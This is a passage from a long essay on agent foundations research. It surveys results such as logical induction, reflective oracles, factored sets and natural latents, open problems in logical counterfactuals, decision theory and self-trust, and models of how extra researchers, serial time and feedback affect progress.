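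There are four ways to factor these four outcomes: into X and Y, into X and Z, into Y and Z, or with a single factor that distinguishes all four. If the independence of X and Z is not a coincidence, X and Z must be orthogonal, and only the factoring into X and Z makes them orthogonal. In that factoring, the history of X is just X and the history of Y contains both X and Z, so X comes before Y and is the bit that was sent.

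The conclusion holds even if there are other factors that we cannot see. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or Z. X and Z are orthogonal, so their histories share no factors, and all of X's history must be in Y's. By the same argument, Y's history also contains all of Z's, so it is larger than X's.

Anyone who had thought of including Z could have reached the same answer with Pearl's rules. The theory's advantage is that it treats all definable variables alike, so nobody has to think of including Z. The method is also fragile, because if the line corrupted 0s slightly more often than 1s, X and Z would no longer be independent and this argument would give no answer.

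Six researchers developed the idea into an alternative to Pearl's causal graphs in *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024). The alternative is meant to represent both probabilistic and deterministic relationships, at every level of description. For example, one model could include both the temperature of a gas and the motion of its molecules, even though the motion completely determines the temperature.

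This case gives the clearest sign that a subject was unexplored. It is natural to count the ways to factor a set. There are 4 for a set of four elements, 1 for any prime number of elements, 1,681 for eight and more than 13 million for twelve. Garrabrant was surprised that the standard online encyclopedia of integer sequences did not list this sequence, and he and his colleagues added it in April 2021.

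### What the results cost

None of these papers records how long the work took, but we can estimate rough upper limits. Logical induction and the first grain of truth result had both appeared by September 2016. MIRI's researchers spent roughly 20 to 40 researcher-years on all their work from 2013 through 2016. Even with a few more for collaborators elsewhere, the two results together must have taken fewer than 50. Logical induction probably took the larger share, since four of the five results that MIRI submitted to Open Philanthropy were about logical uncertainty. Garrabrant published Cartesian frames in 2020 and finite factored sets in September 2021, so finite factored sets probably took him less than two years.

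| Problem | Open since | Main results | Authors of those results | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for unproved mathematics | 1950 or earlier | 2016 | 5 | A new criterion |
| Grain of truth | 1993 | 2015, 2016 and 2025 | 6 | A new kind of oracle |
| Time order without given variables | No clear date | 2021 and 2024 | 6, but 1 for the first result | A new definition of time |

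In all three cases, the decisive step was finding the right definition. Proofs mattered too, especially for the grain of truth problem, but they came later. The hours needed for the next result are hard to estimate because researchers looking for a definition have few signs of how close they are.

The count also leaves out earlier work. Philosophers, logicians and statisticians had written about uncertainty in mathematics for more than sixty years before logical induction, and its inventors could test the new criterion against the properties these writers had listed as desirable. Game theorists had spent two decades on the grain of truth problem. If hours had been enough, these earlier researchers might have solved the problems first. They seem to have lacked a particular combination of ideas, in which limits on computation are part of the definition of a rational agent. The new researchers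 brought that combination, and more people using the old approach might not have.

The slow follow-up is better evidence of a simple shortage of people. The gap in the 2016 grain of truth paper stayed open for about eight years, although the researchers who closed it used oracles that already existed. In a larger field, someone would probably have noticed and fixed it sooner.

### Whether other problems would yield in the same way

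Solved problems are a biased sample because easy problems tend to be solved first, which makes a field look easier than it is. These cases show that some problems in agent foundations needed only a few people, which rules out the most pessimistic view of the subject. They are evidence about the remaining problems only to the extent that those problems are similar.

Only some of these problems were easier to state precisely than the ones that remain. The grain of truth problem was mostly precise, though "a reasonably large class of strategies" leaves room for judgement. But for decades people disagreed about what a solution to logical uncertainty would look like. Logical induction is the most encouraging of the three cases because it shows that a small team can turn a confused question into a precise one. However, the team had an unusually good way to check its answer, because researchers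 had already agreed on many properties they wanted, and most of these followed from a criterion that did not mention them. There is no comparable list for testing a proposed definition of optimization or agency.

The solutions are also highly idealised. Logical inductors need far more computing time than anyone has, players in the grain of truth problem need a shared oracle that no computer can fully provide, and Garrabrant's 2021 theory covers only finite sets. Idealisation is normal in theoretical work (Turing's machines had unlimited tape), but here it may have removed the hardest part of the problem. Emmy's main difficulty is that she is smaller than her world, and a logical inductor avoids much of that difficulty because it has unlimited time to consider every efficient trader. It also isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow from a statement it has ruled out,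 and Emmy needs such answers when she considers an action she is certain not to take.

The three cases are not fully independent either. Logical induction and reflective oracles both deal with self-reference by replacing a yes-or-no answer with a probability that can settle at a stable value. Taylor worked on both, and Garrabrant worked on logical induction and finite factored sets. This overlap might mean only that few people were working on such questions. But the results might also have depended on a few unusually able people, in which case other researchers' hours would be a poor substitute for theirs.

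A new team, which Jeremy Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, may provide some evidence. Its other members are Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Garrabrant. They intend to continue the tradition that produced logical induction, reflective oracles and factored space models, and their current projects include finding better foundations for game theory. They plan to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later, which would add people to roughly the same agenda. But Gillen also hopes to speed up the research with AI, so if results come faster, it will be hard to tell how much the extra people contributed.

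## Problems that still lack an agreed statement or a link to real systems

Most of the field's best-known open problems are held up by the lack of an agreed statement or a link to real systems, rather than by the need for a long proof. Researchers disagree about what would count as a right answer for logical counterfactuals, decision theory and self-trust. Natural abstractions has a clean theorem, but nobody has shown how far it applies to real minds or machines. More researchers would solve these problems sooner only if they could supply the missing statement or link.

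### Logical counterfactuals

Before Emmy acts, she has to consider what would happen if she took actions that she will not take. If her behaviour follows from her source code, this means reasoning from a mathematical falsehood, like asking what would be true if 7 were even. Researchers call such a hypothetical a logical counterfactual.

The standard test case is the five-and-ten problem, in which Emmy chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant analyse it with two short programs that can refer to each other. The universe program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent program spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the five, the payout is *x*, and if the agent takes the ten, the payout is *y*". It takes the five if it proves one in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the ten.

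This looks like a sensible program, but if it searches for long enough, it always takes the five. The trouble comes from a statement we can call *P*: "if the agent takes the five, the payout is $5, and if the agent takes the ten, the payout is $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that *P* is provable. The agent will eventually find the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five and the payout is $5. The first half of *P* is true.
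3. The agent does not take the ten. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after it, so the second half of *P* is also true.
4. Therefore, if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's proof system can establish this, because the argument uses only the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove *P*. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

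Every step is valid. Researchers call the claim that the ten pays nothing a spurious counterfactual, which *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines as a low estimate of an action's value that is provable only because it is self-fulfilling. The agent never takes the ten, so it cannot correct the estimate from experience.

Programmers can repair this particular agent. One repair, raised in the discussion of *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, is the "chicken rule", under which the agent takes the ten if it proves that it will take the five. A reply to *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* concludes that the bug is quite specific. On this view, it appears only because people used the "if" of formal logic instead of the "if" in "what would happen if", and formal systems that avoid it should be easy to invent.

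Demski and Garrabrant give examples of agents that reason with probabilities and fail in much the same way as agents that search for proofs. In one, an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It reasons that it would take the right path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. It concludes that going right is a bad idea, so it goes left. Its probabilities are all well defined, but they give it no useful information about the right path.

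Another idea is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. The agent then learns the effects of one-off actions, but it needs to know the effects of a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard to an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. An unpredictable, one-off theft might go well for the guard, but a settled policy of stealing would cost the guard the job, and random trials would never reveal this.

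The failure also appears in agents built on logical induction. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that spends all its wealth on bets that count only if the agent takes a certain action. These bets make the action look bad, so the agent avoids it. The trader therefore loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round.

Garrabrant informally conjectured that proof length might separate genuine consequences from spurious ones. Roughly, a consequence is genuine if it is much easier to prove that it follows from an action than to prove that the agent won't take that action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which action 1 pays $10 if Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, is consistent and nothing if it is not, while any other action pays $5. Almost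 all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 should pay $10.

Suppose an agent chooses action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so pays $10. If the agent chooses it, such a proof exists. Peano arithmetic can also verify the agent's search and so prove that it chose action 1. Together, these proofs establish that the payout is $10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the payout would be $0. This argument is a short, valid proof that action 1 pays $0. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the agent avoids action 1, because that would also amount to proving its own consistency. The proof-length test therefore counts the $0 as a genuine consequence of action 1, although intuitively it isn't one.

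Researchers can recognise wrong answers like these but have no general account of what makes an answer right. Anyone looking at the five-and-ten problem from outside can see that taking the ten pays $10. According to Demski and Garrabrant, this is easy because the person describing the problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. An agent inside the world can't observe that division.

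They consider that correct counterfactuals may not exist and that agents may simply invent them. They think this would still leave something to explain, since people have no trouble taking the ten over the five. A person certain of taking the ten might think, absurdly, "I'd have to be blind to take the five", but would still choose well. This gives us some reason to think a solution exists, but we have hardly any properties to test it against, whereas researchers had 17 for logical induction.

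### Functional and updateless decision theory

Decision theorists can compare theories on particular cases without first settling what a counterfactual is. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory, an agent should consider what would happen if it chose each option. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, it should consider what would happen if the theory itself recommended each option.

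In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains the difference between causal and functional decision theory using a prisoner called Twinky and her clone. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Twinky shortens her own sentence by confessing, whatever the clone does, so under causal decision theory both confess and serve five years. Under functional decision theory, she reasons that both will receive the same recommendation, so she compares five years with one and stays silent.

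In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game in which Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars, and Bob does best by being honest.

Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, she loses nothing. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, Bob says ½ every time and she loses 25 cents. Before the game, she would want to commit to keeping the card hidden, so under updateless decision theory she hides it even when it is low.

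The theory works if the earlier self could foresee every situation. But Emmy has to think of new possibilities, so her earlier self did not know enough to make all her decisions. Demski and Garrabrant consider this one of the theory's deep difficulties.

Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal. He thought the paper made a significant point but that the theory was wrong. Suppose someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it became public, and they can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under functional decision theory they should refuse, because people known to refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz replies that this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

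William MacAskill, another philosopher, made the same kind of objection in 2019. In his example, an agent must choose between a left box that visibly contains a bomb and a right box that costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it expected the agent to take the right box. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left box and die. Defenders reply that agents with this policy save $100 in practically every case and almost never see a bomb. That is correct on average, but MacAskill's objection is about an agent who can already see the bomb.

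Yudkowsky and Soares try to settle such disputes by comparing results, arguing that agents who follow functional decision theory do better. Schwarz answers that this depends on what we measure. Among people who have already received the blackmailer's letter, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, those known to refuse may do better, but not if someone decides to punish everyone who follows the theory. He also constructs a case in which the theory seems to harm its followers. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he greatly prefers existing. So the theory recommends that he have children and be miserable.

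In a variation on Twinky's case, how well a decision theory does depends on which theories the other prisoners follow. Suppose 90% of prisoners follow functional decision theory (FDT), 10% follow causal decision theory (CDT), the prison pairs them at random, and nobody can tell which kind of partner they have. The FDT prisoners stay silent and serve 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years on average. The CDT prisoners confess and serve 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years on average. CDT prisoners therefore do better in this mixed prison, even though everyone would serve five years if all prisoners followed CDT and only one year if all followed FDT. Researchers would have to agree on which comparison matters before they could use such results to choose a theory.

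Functional decision theory also depends on logical counterfactuals, because it asks what would follow if a mathematical function had an output it does not have. Yudkowsky and Soares identify this as their main open question. Schwarz doubts that anyone has a good model of such suppositions. If mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions, and by that standard any choice would have every possible consequence. He adds that if we suppose the theory gave a different answer to one problem, it is unclear how much else has to change, including its answers to other problems.

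Dai himself has become less confident. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he writes that decision theory used to have one major open problem and now has "a whole bunch more", and that he is not sure updateless decision theory is even on the right track. One new problem concerns values that refer to oneself. Someone about to be copied might care equally about both future copies, but afterwards each copy would care mainly about itself. The original would want to bind the copies to share, and each copy would want to escape the agreement. Updateless decision theory avoids this conflict by assuming that agents don't have such values, but humans seem to have them. Another problem is that the theory applies to agents who can read their own source code, and people cannot use it to work out how closely their decisions match anyone else's.

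New puzzles also appear when researchers combine decision theory with neighbouring subjects. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin and wakes a sleeper once if it lands heads or twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. At each waking she may accept a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. One popular rule for reasoning about one's own existence gives tails a probability of ⅔, because more wakings happen after tails. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, counts the tails bet twice, because accepting now is evidence that she accepts at the other waking too. A sleeper who follows both rules therefore values accepting at ⅔ × $2 − ⅓ × $3, a gain of about 33 cents. But if she accepts at every waking, she wins $2 half the time and loses $3 half the time, an average loss of 50 cents. Many people find each rule attractive on its own. *In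 defense of anthropically updating EDT* starts from the confusion that results from holding both, and defends the combination.

A field can make progress while its list of questions grows. Dai thinks the new problems were always there but few people had noticed them, and a larger field would presumably have found them sooner. Some are also more precise than Newcomb's problem, since anyone can check the sleeper's arithmetic. However, they have not led to agreement on Newcomb's problem. Dai mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, which asks how philosophical questions can be answered. He seems to have concluded that decision theory lacked a way to recognise a correct answer, and more time spent on decision theory itself might not provide one.

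### Self-trust and the Löbian obstacle

Researchers know exactly why their original goal for self-trust is out of reach. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed an agent that acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal, and that wants to build a successor with the same rule. The agent cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because a successor is useful mainly for thinking of things the agent has not. So it wants a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true.

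Löb's theorem rules out this guarantee if the successor uses the same proof system, but an agent can trust a weaker system. Level 0 is some starting system. Level 1 has all the axioms of level 0 plus the assumption that whatever level 0 proves is true. Level 2 adds the same assumption about level 1, and so on. An agent at level 10 can approve a successor at level 9, which can approve one at level 8. After ten generations, the agent is at level 0 and cannot approve any successor in this way. Each generation also has a weaker proof system than the one before, although the purpose was to build something more capable.

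Another way around the obstacle is to settle for the probabilistic trust that logical inductors have in their own future beliefs. But the guarantees for logical inductors don't cover any particular day, and an agent deciding whether to switch on a successor makes one decision that it may be unable to reverse.

Löb's theorem can also make trust easier. A program can play the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating only if it can prove, within a fixed number of steps, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if they can search for long enough, although it might seem that they would wait for each other, find no proof and defect. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each copy would find it and cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" is true if it is provable. Löb's theorem, which also led the other agent to take the five-dollar bill, then implies that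 the statement is provable. A version of the theorem for limited searches extends this argument to programs that search for a fixed number of steps.

A theorem like Löb's establishes a limit, whereas an unsolved problem may still have a solution. Dean and Naibo, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, use such "limitative" results to argue for caution about what AI can achieve in mathematics. One of their examples is that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable, so no amount of thinking will produce one.

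Before anyone proves such a theorem, the two situations can look the same. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?* that people tried to square the circle and trisect the angle for more than 2,000 years before mathematicians proved both impossible. Anyone who blamed the failures on a badly posed question during those years would have been wrong. The impossibility also depends on the tools. Nobody can trisect every angle with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but it becomes possible if the ruler has two marks.

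Researchers studying self-trust are now trying to relax the problem enough to solve it, by looking for conditions under which one agent can justifiably trust another. Trusting another agent could mean, for example, having no wish to change how it makes decisions. Weaker kinds of trust are easy to define, and more researchers would define more of them, but it is harder to say which kind would be enough for an agent that can rewrite itself.

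### Natural latents

Research on natural abstractions has got further, because Wentworth and Lorell found a statement precise enough to prove. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latents will always determine hers, whatever Bob's happen to be. Her latent Λ has to meet two conditions:

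- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, learning *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observable alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose a factory fills two boxes with pencils. The pencils in the two boxes are either all red or all blue, and the factory picks the number for each box separately at random. The colour is a natural latent because anyone can learn it from either box, and once they know it, they can learn nothing more about one box from the contents of the other.

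Bob may think about the boxes differently, because the theorem requires only that his latent satisfies mediation, meaning that it accounts for everything the boxes have in common. His latent could be the complete contents of the first box, for example, which include the colour. Anything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ both reveal must be part of what connects them, and Bob's latent contains everything that connects them, so it must determine any latent that satisfies redundancy.

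Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the contents of either box as his latent, so if Alice's latent is to follow from whatever Bob uses, it must follow from each box alone. This is the redundancy condition. If her latent included the number of pencils in the first box, Bob could not work it out from the second box alone.

Exact natural latents are rare. The heights of two sisters are related, but no exact fact about one sister's height is also a fact about the other's, so no latent satisfies both conditions exactly. The theorem is useful because it also covers latents that satisfy the conditions approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation with an error of at most ε₁ bits, and each observable leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty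 about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent once we know the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority in the first batch nearly satisfies redundancy, because the second batch almost always has the same majority. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

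As a rough check, the majority is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. About 6% of coins meet this condition, and each leaves about one bit of uncertainty. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 2 × 0.058, or 0.12 bits.

Temperature is a more realistic example. Once a gas has settled down, any chunk with many molecules gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. If we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the detailed state of a distant one. So if two physicists make the same predictions about the chunks, and each can fully explain how the chunks are related, both must have information equivalent to the temperature, whatever they call it.

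This is still far from showing that an AI system shares human concepts. The theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is some function of Bob's, but it doesn't limit how hard that function is to compute. An AI system might contain all the information in the human concept of a tree in a form that nobody can extract. The theorem also requires the agents to agree on how to divide the world into *X*₁ and *X*₂, and it doesn't show that minds use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive argument that minds often will, since a natural latent is the smallest summary that connects the observables.

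Wentworth and Lorell cite other people's work on neural networks as evidence that concepts converge in practice. Researchers have found structures in networks that people can interpret, have successfully combined parts of different networks, and have reported that different networks represent things in similar ways. These results fit the hypothesis, but the studies did not test mediation or redundancy. Many networks also learn from human-made text and pictures, so they may pick up human concepts from the data even if those concepts are not natural. Wentworth and Lorell do not report a direct test, which would identify an approximate natural latent in some data, train several different networks on that data, and check whether each one represents the latent in a form that people can extract.

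In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner criticised an earlier version of the theory for a lack of precision and a shortage of experiments. The 2025 theorem largely answers the criticism about precision by giving explicit error bounds, but the criticism about experiments still applies.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) takes another approach to concepts. It is about how to organise information about many things so that someone with a question about a few of them has to look up as little as possible. The hope, similarly, is that any two efficient ways of organising the same information will contain roughly matching concepts. The two approaches lead to related ideas, which is encouraging, though their inventors belong to the same small community. If the theories differ on some concept, experiments on real networks could help to decide between them, whereas no comparable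 test is available for logical counterfactuals.

### Ill-defined, too hard, or unfinished

The table lists what is already precise in each problem and what is still missing.

| Problem | What is already precise | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Logical counterfactuals | Proofs that particular definitions fail | Conditions that a correct definition must meet |
| Decision theory | What each theory recommends in many cases | An agreed way to judge recommendations, and a theory of logical counterfactuals |
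| Self-trust | A proof that the original goal is impossible | Agreement on which weaker kind of trust is enough |
| Natural abstractions | Conditions that guarantee translation between agents | Evidence that real systems meet them, and a way to extract the concepts |

A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum post about how AI is affecting mathematicians, suspects that many problems like these are "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable". The commenter argues that programs in general are too varied to prove much about, so mathematicians make progress only on programs with enough structure. Agent foundations has relied on proofs about arbitrary programs from the beginning, as in the work on self-trust. The commenter's example of an ill-defined problem is logical counterfactuals, where someone would first have to do the philosophical work of listing the properties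 a solution needs. Another participant, a working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these questions, has the same impression.

The commenter gives only an impression and does not claim that progress is impossible. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* observes that people have failed and given up, but nobody has a principled argument that the field's goal is unachievable. A proof that the goal is impossible would also be progress, just as Löb's theorem was progress on self-trust.

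More work on an ill-defined problem also isn't necessarily wasted, because somebody has to find the definition. Another participant in the same discussion says that part of a mathematician's job is to invent languages for things that nobody could previously see. On this view, finding the right statement takes thinker-hours, just as proving it does. Logical induction and natural latents both support this.

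Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped write the logical induction paper, accepts that the work is largely conceptual but doubts that recruiting people for it would help. He writes that pointing people at the parts of the problem that matter doesn't seem to work, because few of them are willing to leave a hard question unresolved for years while still making cumulative progress. He roughly estimates that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to solving alignment, though he allows that he may be deluded about this. The estimate covers much more than agent foundations.

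The commenter who called the problems ill-defined asks for formal versions that are tractable and still relevant to AI. Meeting both requirements is harder than meeting one. The five-and-ten agent is easy to repair if we treat it as a faulty program, but the repair doesn't show how an agent should reason about actions it won't take. Wentworth and Lorell made translation between minds tractable by assuming that the agents already agree on their predictions and on how to divide up the world. Their proof doesn't establish whether an AI system and a human would agree on these things, which depends on the particular systems.

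## Four accounts of the limit: total hours, serial years, exceptional thinkers and feedback

People give four main reasons why these problems remain open: too few people have worked on them, the thinking takes many consecutive (or "serial") years however many people share it, hardly anyone is able enough, and theorists have no way to find out when they are wrong. Each reason corresponds to a simple model of how progress depends on the number of researchers, and the models give very different predictions of what a much larger field would achieve. Some researchers accept more than one reason, such as Soares, who thinks alignment research is short of both serial years and able people.

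### Total hours

The case for a shortage of people starts with head counts. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that about 300 people worked on alignment, against perhaps 100,000 on making machine learning more capable. The 2025 count of people in technical AI safety is about twice as high, at roughly 620. But according to *PSA*, much of that work bears only indirectly on aligning AI systems smarter than people.

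These counts support hiring for alignment in general, but they are weaker evidence about agent foundations. The writer who gave the 300-to-1 ratio also complained that many alignment researchers were doing theory with little connection to real models, and would presumably have sent newcomers to other work.

Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on its review of MIRI, has supported adding theorists. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview from his time at OpenAI, he divided alignment work into three kinds: conceptual work on approaches that would still be safe in very powerful systems, experiments on human reasoning, and implementing the ideas in machine learning. He said he was "pretty excited" for anyone with reasonable aptitude to try the conceptual work. He thought this work was hard to spend money on but a very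 good place to add people who like theory.

"Reasonable aptitude" is a much lower bar than MIRI set when it looked for unusual mathematicians who shared its research taste. However, Christiano did not claim that twice as many people would get results twice as fast, and his conceptual work covers more than agent foundations. He also said that many of his conclusions from six years earlier were wrong. He used to think that a safe AI system must understand exactly what humans want over the very long term, but came to think that it mostly has to let people stay informed and correct its course. More hours of thought can evidently change how a researcher understands the problem, as well as bring a fixed problem closer to its solution.

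Economists have a standard formula for how research effort turns into knowledge:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^φ

Here *A* is the stock of knowledge, d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it grows, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ describes how the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. If λ is lower, the rate rises by less, because some of the extra people repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Earlier results make later ones easier to find if φ is positive, while a negative φ means that researchers find the easy results first and the remaining ones get harder.

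A hundred times as many researchers would make progress 100^1 = 100 times as fast if λ is 1, and 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast if λ is 0.5. Rearranging the formula shows that φ doesn't affect this gain. The time needed to get from knowledge *A*₀ to knowledge *A*₁ with a constant staff is

*t* = (1 / (δ × *L*^λ)) × ∫ *A*^(−φ) d*A*, with the integral running from *A*₀ to *A*₁.

The number of researchers appears only in the first factor. The second factor contains φ and the distance still to go, so it measures how hard the problem is. Suppose a field needs ten times its present knowledge and would take ten years at today's pace to add as much knowledge as it already has.

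| Effect of earlier results | Present staff | 100 times the staff, λ = 0.5 | 100 times the staff, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They help (φ = 0.5) | 43 years | 4.3 years | 5 months |
| No effect (φ = 0) | 90 years | 9 years | 11 months |
| The rest gets harder (φ = −1) | 495 years | 50 years | 5 years |

In the bottom row, the field is short of people and its problem is very hard. A hundredfold increase in staff helps a great deal, but with λ at 0.5 the answer is still 50 years away. People who think total hours are the limit must therefore believe both that λ is fairly high and that the distance to a solution is moderate. Agent foundations' record is too short to estimate either exponent, so the figures have to come from other fields.

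The economist Phil Trammell thinks the formula is wrong for very large numbers of researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he points out that a factory that doubles all its inputs can double its output, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced little more than one team would. The formula allows for this by letting λ be less than 1, yet it still implies that with enough researchers, progress can be as fast as we like. As a counterexample, Trammell describes a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

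Trammell proposes that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing up their work, coordinating it and combining the results. Adding researchers helps until they reach the ceiling set by those means, after which more people add nothing until someone finds a better way to share the work. He thinks researchers were usually the scarcer of the two in the past, which suggests that most fields could absorb a few hundred more people. Agent foundations may be an exception with an unusually low ceiling, because it lacks much of what lets scientists divide up work, such as agreed questions, textbooks and experienced supervisors.

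### Serial years

Nate Soares described the problem of serial time with a toy model. In it, aligning an advanced AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are split into 180 separate pieces that each take one person five years. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, and nobody can finish them sooner because each year's work needs the results of the year before.

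With *N* researchers who never waste any time, the project takes at least 1,000/*N* years, because that is how long they need to put in the hours. It also takes at least 25 years, because of the long pieces. The minimum is therefore the larger of the two:

*T* = max(1,000/*N*, 25).

Ten people need 100 years and 20 people need 50. Forty people need 25 years, because four each take a long piece while the other 36 each complete five of the 180 short pieces. Four hundred people also need 25 years. The extra 360 can finish the short pieces much sooner, but if they join the four people on the long pieces, they have to wait for results that do not exist yet. In the economists' terms, λ is 1 up to 40 people and 0 after that.

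Soares acknowledged that only some of the work would be efficient. He suggested that the 900 person-years might take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. This raises the number of people needed but leaves the 25 years unchanged.

Soares was arguing against researchers who justified speeding up AI by saying that their work advanced alignment even more. In his example, if advanced AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves 24, which is too few for the long pieces, even if all 900 person-years of other work get done in return. The numbers are invented, and he says his actual view is more complicated, but he does expect serial time to be a key resource and considers 25 years optimistic.

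His main reason comes from the history of mathematics and physics. He thinks fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas. The people who developed these ideas find it hard to see past them, so progress has to wait for students who learn the half-finished theory well enough to understand what is still confusing about it, and who are young enough to find a completely new approach. His examples include quantum physics and analysis, the branch of mathematics that grew out of calculus. If alignment needs three such changes, even a large field could not fit them into five years. He considers theories of minds and optimization the clearest case of serial work. Observing the behaviour of existing AI systems is much easier to divide among many people.

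Soares also reports that strong alignment researchers rarely "stack", so four times as many would not finish in a quarter of the time. Yudkowsky, Christiano, Wentworth and Kosoy know of his work and each other's, but he thinks none of the four speeds up the others' programmes. Each new person with a strong vision sets off in a new direction. Assistants and a like-minded colleague might make one such person twice as fast. Soares tried several ways to get research leaders to work in the same direction, and failed. He argues that if each direction takes 30 years, adding more directions doesn't bring the first success any closer.

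One reader replied that research times are surely random. If a researcher has a 1 in 30 chance of succeeding in any given year, success takes 30 years on average. With *n* researchers on separate paths, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about *n* times as high, so the average wait for the first success is about 30/*n* years. Ten people would wait three years, the same as if they had divided the work perfectly. Another reader pointed out that the wait doesn't shrink this much if every path has a minimum length. If each path takes 20 years plus a random delay averaging ten, the first success comes after about 20 + 10/*n* years. One person then needs 30 years on average, ten people need 21 and a hundred need just over 20.

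Other readers thought that researchers help each other more than Soares allows, since even a failed approach shows newcomers what went wrong and lets them start closer to a solution. One blamed the community's habits, saying that university researchers have trouble publishing reinvented ideas, while on alignment forums a new formalism gets more attention than an extension of someone else's. If so, better incentives would lead researchers to build on each other's work. In a separate discussion, people suggested giving theorists tutors and assistants so that they make more progress in each year of thought. This would somewhat shorten the long stretches of serial work, but it wouldn't let researchers divide them up.

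Logical induction and finite factored sets each took MIRI's researchers a few years at most, so the field's results don't show a minimum anywhere near 25 years. But logical induction came from newcomers to a question that others had studied for decades, which is roughly the pattern Soares describes. Decision theory fits his account less well, because two generations of philosophers have not agreed on Newcomb's problem. Progress there may require more time, but it also requires something else.

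Soares describes agent foundations as neglected and would still like a larger network of people working on it. His model is a reason to hire early, because the long pieces of work can't start until somebody takes them on.

### Exceptional thinkers

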